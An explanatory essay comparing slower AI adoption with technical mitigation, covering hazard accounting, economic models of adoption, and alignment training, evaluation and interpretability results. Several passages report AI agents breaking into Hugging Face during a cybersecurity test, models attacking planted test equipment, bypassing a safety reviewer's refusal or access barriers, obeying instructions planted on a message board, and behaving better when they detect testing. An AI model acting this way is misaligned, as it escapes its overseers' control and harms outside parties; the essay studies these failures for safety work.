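# Slowing AI adoption or making AI safer: how two strategies for reducing AI risk compare

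## What can be slowed, and what can be mitigated?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing computer code. It has spread quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research published before December 2025, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading systems each week. It also describes the harms that come with AI: fraud and cyberattacks, false answers in work where mistakes hurt people, disruption to jobs and, in scenarios that experts sharply disagree about, AI systems that nobody can bring back under control.

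People who want less of this harm can try to slow adoption, or they can leave adoption alone and rely on technical mitigation. Adoption is the spread of AI through firms, public bodies and daily life, measured by how many people use it, for what, and how heavily they rely on it. Technical mitigation covers methods that lower the harm from a given model at a given level of use, such as testing, misuse filters, monitoring and alignment training (training a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "mitigation" only for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, so a company's insurance against its chatbot's errors would not count on its own.

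"Slowing AI" can mean three things. A developer can train stronger models more slowly, or train them at full speed and release them later. Society can also take longer to adopt models that have already been released. Each of these can happen without the other two, as following one model from training to use shows.

### One model, from training to wide use

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The first stage is development, which covers researching, building and training the model. Developers gather and clean an immense collection of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they run this material through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the model acquires broad knowledge. Post-training then refines its behaviour, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing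 a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Few organisations can pay that, so few can choose to slow this stage. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several. A company with a lead over its rivals can use that time for safety work, but only until they catch up. It can also drop out of the race, but the remaining companies will continue to create the danger. A government can regulate every company in its territory, and several governments can bind one another by treaty, which Carlsmith considers the hardest case. Governments have one source of leverage, because frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain.

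Technical mitigation can also start this early. Developers can filter dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, then attack it themselves and use the successful attacks in further training. They can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous skill, although Ziosi and colleagues note that determined users can often restore the skill.

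Deployment, or putting a model to use, usually starts inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Staff use the model to write software and, increasingly, to help with the research that produces its successor. The company decides almost alone how fast this happens. The paper examines more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and finds that most could be read to cover internal use but that governance aimed at it appears to be absent. It proposes mitigations including tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend), limits on who may use the system and for what, and continuous monitoring. Developers can also confine a model to a sandbox, an environment from which it cannot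 directly affect the outside world.

External deployment means offering the model to customers or the public. The developer can release it to a small group first and then widen access, and regulators can demand evidence of safety before release. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can screen requests and answers, close the accounts of abusive users and withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. No one can recall the copies, so anyone who wants to be confident of slowing an open-weight model's spread has to act before its release.

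Adoption comes next, and the people who set its pace are mostly outside the AI industry: employers, hospital boards, school heads, ministries and individual users. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. Adoption also varied widely by country, from over half the working-age population in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer economies. Adopters can do some of the mitigation themselves. A bank can deny an AI agent permission to move money. A hospital can require a doctor to check each diagnosis, though people tend to trust such systems too much, which makes the check less reliable than it seems.

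No single safeguard along this path is reliable, so developers combine several across training, deployment and later monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth, meaning that if one layer fails, another may catch the problem.

Slowing one stage can leave the others untouched, or even speed them up. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may hold back public release for competitive reasons while they keep using their best systems internally. The public would then see a slowdown even though research inside the company had not slowed. The reverse can also happen. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how an AI company divides its computing power, describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under this proposal, a company would temporarily stop improving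 its models and devote all its computing power to customers. That would halt development but may well accelerate adoption.

That proposal is a pause, which means temporarily but completely stopping a named activity, in this case the training of stronger models. Pacing is milder: it slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Neither term refers to AI adoption unless someone specifies it.

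### State hazard and step hazard

Whether delay helps depends on how the danger arises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks come from remaining in a certain condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because Earth will have been exposed for longer. Step risks come from a transition, and their size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes the creation of the first artificial superintelligence as a step risk, a single event with a spike of danger around it.

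For AI models, state hazard is danger that grows the longer a model of a given capability exists or is in use. A deployed model that sometimes acts against its developers' intentions has more chances to do damage in two years than in one. Step hazard is danger that comes from each advance to a more capable model, however long the advance takes. A stronger model may have dangerous properties that nobody has yet observed, whether its training lasts three months or nine.

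The earlier literature tends to treat AI as only a step risk. Gan counts both kinds, which seems more accurate now that companies run powerful models every day while they train the next ones. He measures each as a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't already. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%.

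To illustrate the effect of delay with invented figures, suppose that today's model has a state hazard of 0.002 a month and that advancing to its successor has a step hazard of 0.10. If the successor arrives after 12 months, the total hazard is 0.024 + 0.10 = 0.124, a probability of about 11.7%. If the developer takes 24 months and does nothing else differently, the total is 0.148, or about 13.8%. The slower path is more dangerous because it includes the same step and twice as many months of exposure. Similarly, a pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, and the developer still faces the same step when the pause ends.

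Delay can therefore reduce this kind of danger only if something improves in the meantime. Safety research is the usual candidate, because it can make the present model and every later one less dangerous. Gan says the central unknown in his analysis is how quickly research lowers that danger.

### Amount of use and harm per use

For harm that users bring about or suffer, a simpler piece of accounting is enough:

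total harm = amount of use × harm per use

Slowing adoption reduces how much AI is used, while technical mitigation reduces the harm per use. If a medical chatbot held a million conversations a month and one in 10,000 led to serious harm, 100 people a month would be seriously harmed. Halving either the number of conversations or the rate of harm would reduce that to 50, and halving both would reduce it to 25.

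Because the two quantities multiply, success with one strategy shrinks what the other can add. If engineers cut the chatbot's rate of harm to one in 100,000, it hurts 10 people a month, and halving its use then spares five people where it would once have spared 50. Slower adoption is worth most where mitigation works badly. (It also has a cost that the identity leaves out, since fewer conversations mean fewer patients helped.)

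The identity is true by definition as long as "harm per use" means the average, but that average can change. If a slowdown deters careful users but not fraudsters, use falls and harm per use rises. Ziosi and colleagues point out that harm often results from a system's cumulative behaviour rather than from a single use. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A test of any one conversation could have missed the pattern. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a further shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. On that path, later uses may do more damage than earlier ones, so slowing adoption would reduce harm more than proportionally.

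The identity doesn't cover harm that arises before release. If a model breaks out of the company that is testing it, nobody has adopted it yet, so no hospital or employer could have lowered the risk by waiting. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such testing could be counted as "use", but only people who work for the developer or have authority over it could reduce that use.

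### Where five risks arise

The table lists five of the most discussed risks by the stage at which each mainly arises. These placements are judgements, based largely on Bengio and colleagues and on Stix and colleagues.

| Risk | Main stage | How it arises there | Technical mitigation that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | External deployment | A criminal or hostile group gets access, by subscription or by download | Filtered training data, refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring of users |
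| Errors in high-stakes work | Adoption | Organisations act on false or flawed output | Training for accuracy, answers checked against a database, human review, limited permissions |
| Job loss | Adoption | Employers replace workers, or stop hiring juniors | Very little; a more reliable model may replace more people |
| Concentration of power | Internal deployment | A company uses its own AI to pull ahead, unobserved | Monitoring and logs of internal use, if outsiders can see them |
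| Loss of control | Development and internal deployment | A model with unintended goals gains access and the ability to evade oversight | Alignment training, tests for deception, sandboxing, monitoring of the model's reasoning |

Of the risks in the table, the two strategies differ most on job loss. Most mitigation aims to make a model do its task properly, and models that do so are the ones that displace translators and copywriters. The pace of adoption, however, affects job loss directly. Bengio and colleagues expect milder effects, and more time for workers and governments to adapt, if capabilities grow gradually and firms adopt them slowly.

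Two of the other risks extend beyond their main stage. Concentration of power continues into adoption, because automation may shift income from workers to the owners of the firms that build or use AI. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, also depends on where people install the systems. Bengio and colleagues emphasize how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. An AI agent that runs part of an electricity grid has opportunities to undermine human control that a shop's chatbot lacks. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a passive form, in which people gradually give up control by relying on AI for their decisions, without any system rebelling. Slower adoption directly addresses the passive form but does much less about a model that escapes from a laboratory.

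### What the two camps dispute

Two groups argue about these strategies. Critics find it implausible that AI will wipe out humanity, and they judge the technology mainly by how present systems affect workers, users and the public. Researchers who fear loss of control believe that people could become unable to correct future systems, with consequences as severe as human extinction. This group includes Katja Grace, who made a case for slowing down in a 2022 essay, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who argued for pacing in 2026. When critics talk of slowing AI, they are likely to mean its use in hospitals, offices and schools, while the researchers usually mean training runs. Both groups can therefore support "slowing AI" while wanting quite different policies.

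Neither group has to choose between the two strategies. A health service can wait a year to buy a diagnostic tool while the maker reduces the tool's error rate. The strategies are even more closely linked in AI development, because safety research takes time and slowing down achieves little without that research. Carlsmith argues for both. He wants societies at least to "build the brakes", so that they can slow development if evidence of danger grows. He also disagrees with some advocates of restraint, who think safety researchers should give up nearly all technical work to campaign for restraint.

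People still disagree about which strategy deserves priority, which should come first, and who gets the resources. The order matters because evidence about AI risks arrives more slowly than new models do. A government that restricts AI early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Resources are scarce, and a company's safety researchers, capability researchers and customers all use the same chips.

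## When does slower adoption reduce risk?

A government deciding whether to allow AI in its schools has to choose before it knows how much harm AI will do there. Economists have a long-standing theory of such choices, developed for companies investing in projects of uncertain value. As *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) summarises the theory, a company should generally demand more than a positive expected return before making an investment it cannot undo, because keeping the choice open has value, which economists call option value.

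Several economists have applied this reasoning to AI that might harm society. Their advice ranges from adopting it gradually over decades to adopting it immediately, and much of the disagreement comes from one assumption about how society learns whether the technology is harmful.

### A two-year example

Suppose a country is deciding whether to adopt AI over a two-year period. The technology has a 0.8 probability of being safe, in which case full adoption yields +10 a year, and a 0.2 probability of being harmful, in which case it yields −30 a year. The units are arbitrary, and a gain next year counts as much as a gain now. On average, full adoption yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, so a country that could never learn more about whether the technology is safe should adopt it immediately.

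| First year | Can the country undo adoption? | What it learns by the second year | Calculation | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully | No | Makes no difference | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Wait | No | The truth, from outside research | 0 + 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Wait | No | Nothing | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| Adopt in 10% of the economy | No | The truth, from the trial | 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 | 7.6 |
| Adopt fully | Yes | The truth, from use | 2 + 0.8 × 10 | 10 |

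If the research succeeds, waiting for it has an expected value of 8, compared with 4 for adopting now. The country gives up an expected benefit of 2 in the first year but avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 30 in the second, which is an expected loss of 6. If the research finds nothing, the country has given up a year of benefits for no gain, and waiting is the worst choice in the table. The trial does slightly worse than waiting for successful research, because a harmful technology would remain in a tenth of the economy, but it does far better than full adoption or idle waiting.

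If the country can undo adoption, it does best to start at once. It gets the first year's expected benefit, learns whether adoption is harmful, and stops if it is.

Because the odds and payoffs are the same in every row, the case for slower adoption depends on whether the country can reverse adoption and on where its knowledge comes from. Many real decisions lie between the extremes. Suppose the truth becomes known after a year whatever the country does, and adoption has a probability *s* of being irreversible. Full adoption now is then worth 10 − 6*s* and waiting is worth 8, so waiting is better only if *s* is greater than one third.

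### Learning by waiting

The best-known economic case for slow adoption is *Regulating Transformative Technologies* by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024). They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back. They suggest secondary schools as an example, since removing language models from them may be impossible even after it becomes clear that students learn less.

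In this model, each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the chance that one will ever come. The estimate falls at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also think it is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

A sector should switch when

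yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × lifetime loss if it cannot switch back

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind, *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. The sectors with the least potential for damage therefore switch first, and the others follow. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and accelerates once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

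To show how slow adoption could be, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that any disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, leave half the affected sectors stuck with the new technology, and cause damages of one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the probability of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

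Society should take longer to adopt the better technology for two reasons. The potential damage grows along with capability, and most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of them. With these numbers, the faster-growing technology enters its first sectors around year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one. By year 30, though, it should be in only about 14% of sectors, compared with 29%.

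These durations are illustrations, and the longer one is fragile because it depends on the 3.8% growth rate being just below the model's 4% discount rate. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology produces. Faster improvement then justifies more adoption, although gradual adoption is still best. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay again, even when the expected damage is small.

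Private companies would adopt too early, and perhaps in the wrong order, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A regulator could correct both problems with a separate tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage its companies ignore, but would need detailed knowledge to set it. A uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. A regulator who knows which sectors are the most dangerous can bar them from using the technology until a set date and let the others adopt it freely. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and prove that some version of it improves on no regulation.

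### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that time alone brings knowledge, which he calls "lab learning", and models learning by doing instead. In his two-period model, AI is either beneficial or harmful on balance. If it is harmful, the chance that society notices in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Delaying all adoption would therefore produce no evidence about whether AI is harmful.

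Gans finds that if society can reverse adoption, it should either adopt fully at once or never adopt. Immediate adoption can be right even for a pessimist, because what society learns from use can justify an expected loss at first. In the two-year example, a country that cannot learn should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25%. A country that learns from use and can stop should adopt at any probability up to 40%. At 40%, its expected loss of 6 in the first year equals its expected gain of 6 in the second. A pause would not make such a country safer in any lasting way, because it would know no more when the pause ended.

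If adoption is irreversible, a planner who would have adopted AI anyway has a reason to hold back in the first period, in case the news is bad. One who would otherwise have rejected it may have a reason to adopt a little, in case the absence of bad news justifies adopting more. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility calls for precaution, but he disagrees that precaution always means less adoption than there would be if nobody could learn.

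A small trial works only if a small amount of use is informative. The 10% trial in the table is certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful. On Gans's assumption, it would have only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful technology, and its value would drop from 7.6 to 2.74, which is less than the 4 from adopting everywhere at once. The best choice would be to adopt in two-thirds of the economy, far more than a small trial, for a value of about 4.67.

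Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A diagnostic tool that misreads scans will misread them in one hospital much as it would in a hundred. Gans gives the opposite example of a new social media algorithm, whose short-term effects may look harmless even though it affects behaviour more broadly once many people use it. Laboratory tests can detect a system's direct effects, but they also tend to miss what happens after people adapt to it.

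Governments already use sandboxes, which are supervised spaces for trying out new technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, note that regulators in over 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology by 2020, and that the European Union's AI Act requires member states to create them for AI. (In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, "sandbox" instead means a temporary ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors.) Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator should first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or try it in a sandbox, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxing expected harm works less well, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

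Individual companies face a similar choice for their own reasons. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, finds that a pilot is better than waiting only when the skills a company gains from it are worth more than the pilot costs. His model concerns profit and leaves out harm to others. It also suggests that fast progress can slow full adoption without regulation, since a company may not want to install a system now if that system will benefit little from next year's improvement.

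In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) also argued for making AI adoption more reversible. Reversibility depends partly on design. A tax office can abandon an AI system that fails if it has kept its old software running and its staff practiced in using it. Maintaining this backup costs money, but it would let the office adopt AI sooner at the same risk.

### How mitigation changes the best pace

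Technical mitigation changes these calculations by reducing the loss if the technology turns out to be harmful. In the irreversible version of the two-year example, waiting for research was worth 8 and adopting now was worth 4. If engineers could cut the yearly loss from 30 to 20, both would be worth 8. If they could cut the loss below 20, adopting now would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse, but they leave this possibility out of their model.

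Gans finds that mitigation can favor slower or faster adoption, depending on how society learns about harms and whether it can reverse adoption. When society learns from use and can reverse adoption, mitigation weakens the case for hurrying, because there is less damage to discover early. When society learns in the laboratory and cannot reverse adoption, mitigation makes a mistake less harmful and so permits faster adoption. Most of his examples of mitigation are social measures, such as spending on social security and education. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard inside the model, provided that it works about as well as people believe. A country that speeds up adoption because of a safeguard that later fails could end up worse off than if it had never had the safeguard.

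### Why a speed limit

A regulator may not know which kind of learning will matter, and it often knows less than AI companies do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both problems. In the model, a company scales up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and can never scale it back down. Information arrives as the scale grows and as time passes. The company learns everything the regulator learns and possibly more. It is more eager than society to continue scaling, either because it escapes some of the harm or because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator does not know how eager the company is or what it will learn.

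Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, and revises the cap as that information changes. Below the cap, the company pays nothing extra and can scale up as slowly as it likes.

They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. A rule's worst-case guarantee is how well society does when the company's knowledge and motives are as unfavourable as possible under that rule. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case no rule can do better than letting the regulator steer, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that.

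The speed limit does at least this well in every other case too. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets the scale the regulator would have chosen. If the company stays below the cap, it gives up profits it was free to take, so it must have learned something discouraging or want to stay small in case bad news comes later. Because the company is more eager than society to scale up, any reason strong enough to hold it back is strong enough for society too, so stopping short of the cap can only improve society's expected outcome.

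A tax alone does not guarantee this. In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo describe "weak optimism", in which a company grows slightly more confident as long as no disaster happens. That is enough for it to continue and pay the tax, although a regulator with the same information would want it to stop. This is most likely with rare, extreme harms, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, because there are few small warnings beforehand. The losses can then be arbitrarily large, whereas a cap would have stopped the company however confident it was.

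Some other rules offer the same guarantee as the speed limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that they must all contain the same cap and let the company reach it without a net penalty. Otherwise a company with no bad news might stop too early. A rule could still pay the company to move closer to the cap, but the payment would also push it towards the cap when it had private reasons to slow down. Partway through such a scheme, a regulator would see that it could do better by cancelling the payment. The plain speed limit has no such payment, so it is the only one of these rules that a regulator would never later want to replace. Economists call this property time-consistency. It matters because a company that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour now to influence the new ones.

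The guarantee is only that the cap is the best a regulator can do with the information it has, so a badly informed regulator will set a bad cap. The regulator also has to be able to measure scale and enforce the limit, and the authors leave open how it would do so, where the limit should be and who should decide. The model can also include a second reason for going slowly, which is to give safety research time to work, though Gan points out that exposure continues during each extra month a lab spends on research.

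Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They also do not conclude that AI needs a speed limit now. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Which AI harms fit which model?

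Errors in a narrow medical tool fit the reversible case fairly well because the hospital can usually switch the tool off. Gans notes that testing before release is already common for drugs and medical treatments. Delaying adoption is worthwhile while the tests run, but probably not for much longer.

Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of adoption that society may be unable to reverse. Gans uses education as an example of effects that laboratory tests can miss. AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but it may also give them new and personalised ways to learn. If both papers are right, schools are a harder case, because adoption may be irreversible but people need to use AI there to learn its effects. Neither rapid adoption nor simply waiting is then attractive. A trial would have to be large enough to show how teachers and pupils adapt, perhaps covering all the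 schools in a district, and there would have to be a realistic way to end it.

Whether waiting reduces the risk of misuse depends largely on how the developer releases the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can learn from use and correct some of its mistakes, but it can't take back published weights. Testers can also find at least some dangerous abilities before release, such as skill at breaking into computers. Open-weight release is therefore close to the row of the table where waiting for outside research is best, as long as someone does that research.

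Society would learn little about job loss by waiting, because the size of the effect depends on how employers and workers respond. Slower adoption can still help by giving people time to adapt, but none of the three models includes that benefit. In all three, harm depends on how much AI society uses at a given time, regardless of how quickly it reached that level.

Gans excludes the concentration of power from his analysis. He doubts that learning about the technology, in a laboratory or in the market, can do much to guide policy on this problem, which he thinks calls for broader institutional change.

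Learning by use works worst for loss of control, because the first clear evidence could be an AI system that people can no longer stop. Smaller incidents could give a warning, but their absence would be weak evidence of safety if the danger appears only in more capable AI systems. The case for slower adoption therefore depends on learning from tests, research and minor failures before an irreversible loss of control. Passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for more and more decisions, fits the adoption models better. It could still be hard to catch, because each step may be easy to reverse at first and very hard to reverse 10 years later.

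### What the models leave out

All three models are simpler than the decision they describe. Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, treat whether a technology is harmful as a single unknown fact. But AI developers keep replacing their systems, and evidence about this year's may be of little use in judging the next. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model partly allows for this, because new information can change the meaning of earlier signals. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society is neutral towards risk, so a one-in-five chance of losing 30 is as bad as a certain loss of 6. People thinking about extinction may reasonably reject that assumption.

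The models also have a single regulator or planner with no rivals. Gans observes that policymakers mostly act for one country and can learn from adoption elsewhere. Each country then has a reason to let others go first, so the world may learn too little. The problem is worse among developers. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), if the leader pauses alone, a rival overtakes it after about 12 months.

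The models also leave out harm that arises before release. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and it does no damage until someone does. Gans also assumes that all damage comes from adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap could apply to development as well as deployment, but only if the regulator could see what companies were building internally.

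This limits how far the models apply to the debate over pausing. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. During that pause, hospitals and schools could have kept adopting existing AI systems and learning from them. Gans presents his result as a reply to the letter, which he describes as a call for a pause on AI adoption.

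## How much risk can technical mitigation remove?

In the economic models, the modeller picks a number for mitigation. Engineers have to show that their safeguards work, usually by running a difficult test on a model with the safeguard and on one without it, then counting the failures. This measures the relative improvement on one test. To estimate the reduction in harm, they would also need to know how often the tested situations arise in real use and how much damage each failure does. For most AI risks, nobody has good figures for either.

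More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It sorts the research into four areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient. Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations by where they act, from the training data to the wider ecosystem, and warn that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus.

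### Alignment training

In alignment training, developers show a model examples of good behaviour or reward it for behaving well, which gradually makes such behaviour more likely. This can reduce errors by teaching the model to admit ignorance, and misuse by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. It is also a central defence against loss of control, because a model without unintended goals has less reason to evade oversight.

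Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much such training can achieve when AI agents devise it. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

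For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, with access to one another's results. Each of the five proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open-weight model on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five public tests. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions, and a separate AI monitor read their code to enforce this.

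The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test. This mean drops to zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method could not score well by improving on only one test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

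For all ten failures, the winning method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked in models up to 4.7 times larger. They helped on almost every failure when an AI auditor held simulated conversations with the model and tried to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvement was far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy, for instance, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

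Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a method is. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. If that holds for other kinds of safety work, it would raise safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger.

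In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only around 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

All this concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. If a failure is new or very rare, the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They also did not check whether the gains last when a developer further trains the model extensively for other tasks.

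### Evaluation before release

A test makes a model safer only if the developer responds to the results by fixing the model, restricting it or holding it back. Evaluators look for dangerous skills, which matter for misuse, and for dangerous tendencies, which matter for loss of control.

Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with an earlier model called GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its tests grew out of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI took a set of very hard cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to capture hidden text called a flag, and planted a second flag in the equipment that ran the exercises. A well-aligned model should leave that equipment alone, however often it fails at the real task. Astra never attacked the planted flag, even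 though it solved the real task in only 1.3% of runs. Sol attacked it in more than half of its runs.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flag | A substantial attack on the test equipment | 55.4% | 0% |
| Refused command | Retrying or bypassing after a safety reviewer said no | 5% | 0% |
| Warning or access barrier | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
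| Strangers' message board | Following improper instructions found there | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the tests with refused commands and access barriers after Astra's training had ended. Astra cannot have learned those particular scenarios, so its improvement probably reflects a more general change in its behavior. Astra improved less where the risk is ordinary mistakes. On HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' questions out of 100, Astra got 64.7 and Sol got 60.5.

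A model that fails none of 1,000 independent test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% level of confidence, because 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.05. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 3,000 failures. The 0.3% limit also assumes that the real tasks resemble the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of failures in a test does not establish reliability elsewhere.

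A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and OpenAI lists it among the limits of its results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness when testing that model.

To get closer to real conditions, OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol. This improvement is much smaller than a fall from 55% to zero, but it is probably the better guide to how the models behave in ordinary work.

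Some of the published conclusions are judgements rather than frequencies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the company's overall rating of alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", which is part of a still more capable line of Anthropic models. Anthropic's estimate of the risk has therefore risen as its models have become more capable.

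### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers that pass through its network as it runs. They mainly aim to identify when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, the problem that behavioural tests handle worst. If researchers could see that detection inside the network, they would know how far to trust the good behaviour.

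Some of this research is already used in other defences. Earlier work found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity, which engineers can adjust. Chen and colleagues' agents combined safety training with edits to this direction when they worked on jailbreaks, but the scores measure only the combined effect, not how much the edits contributed. For now, the case for interpretability rests mostly on the gaps that other methods leave, and much less on measured reductions in failures.

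### Filters against misuse

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will sometimes answer them anyway. Developers therefore add filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. These filters matter most for criminal hacking and biological weapons.

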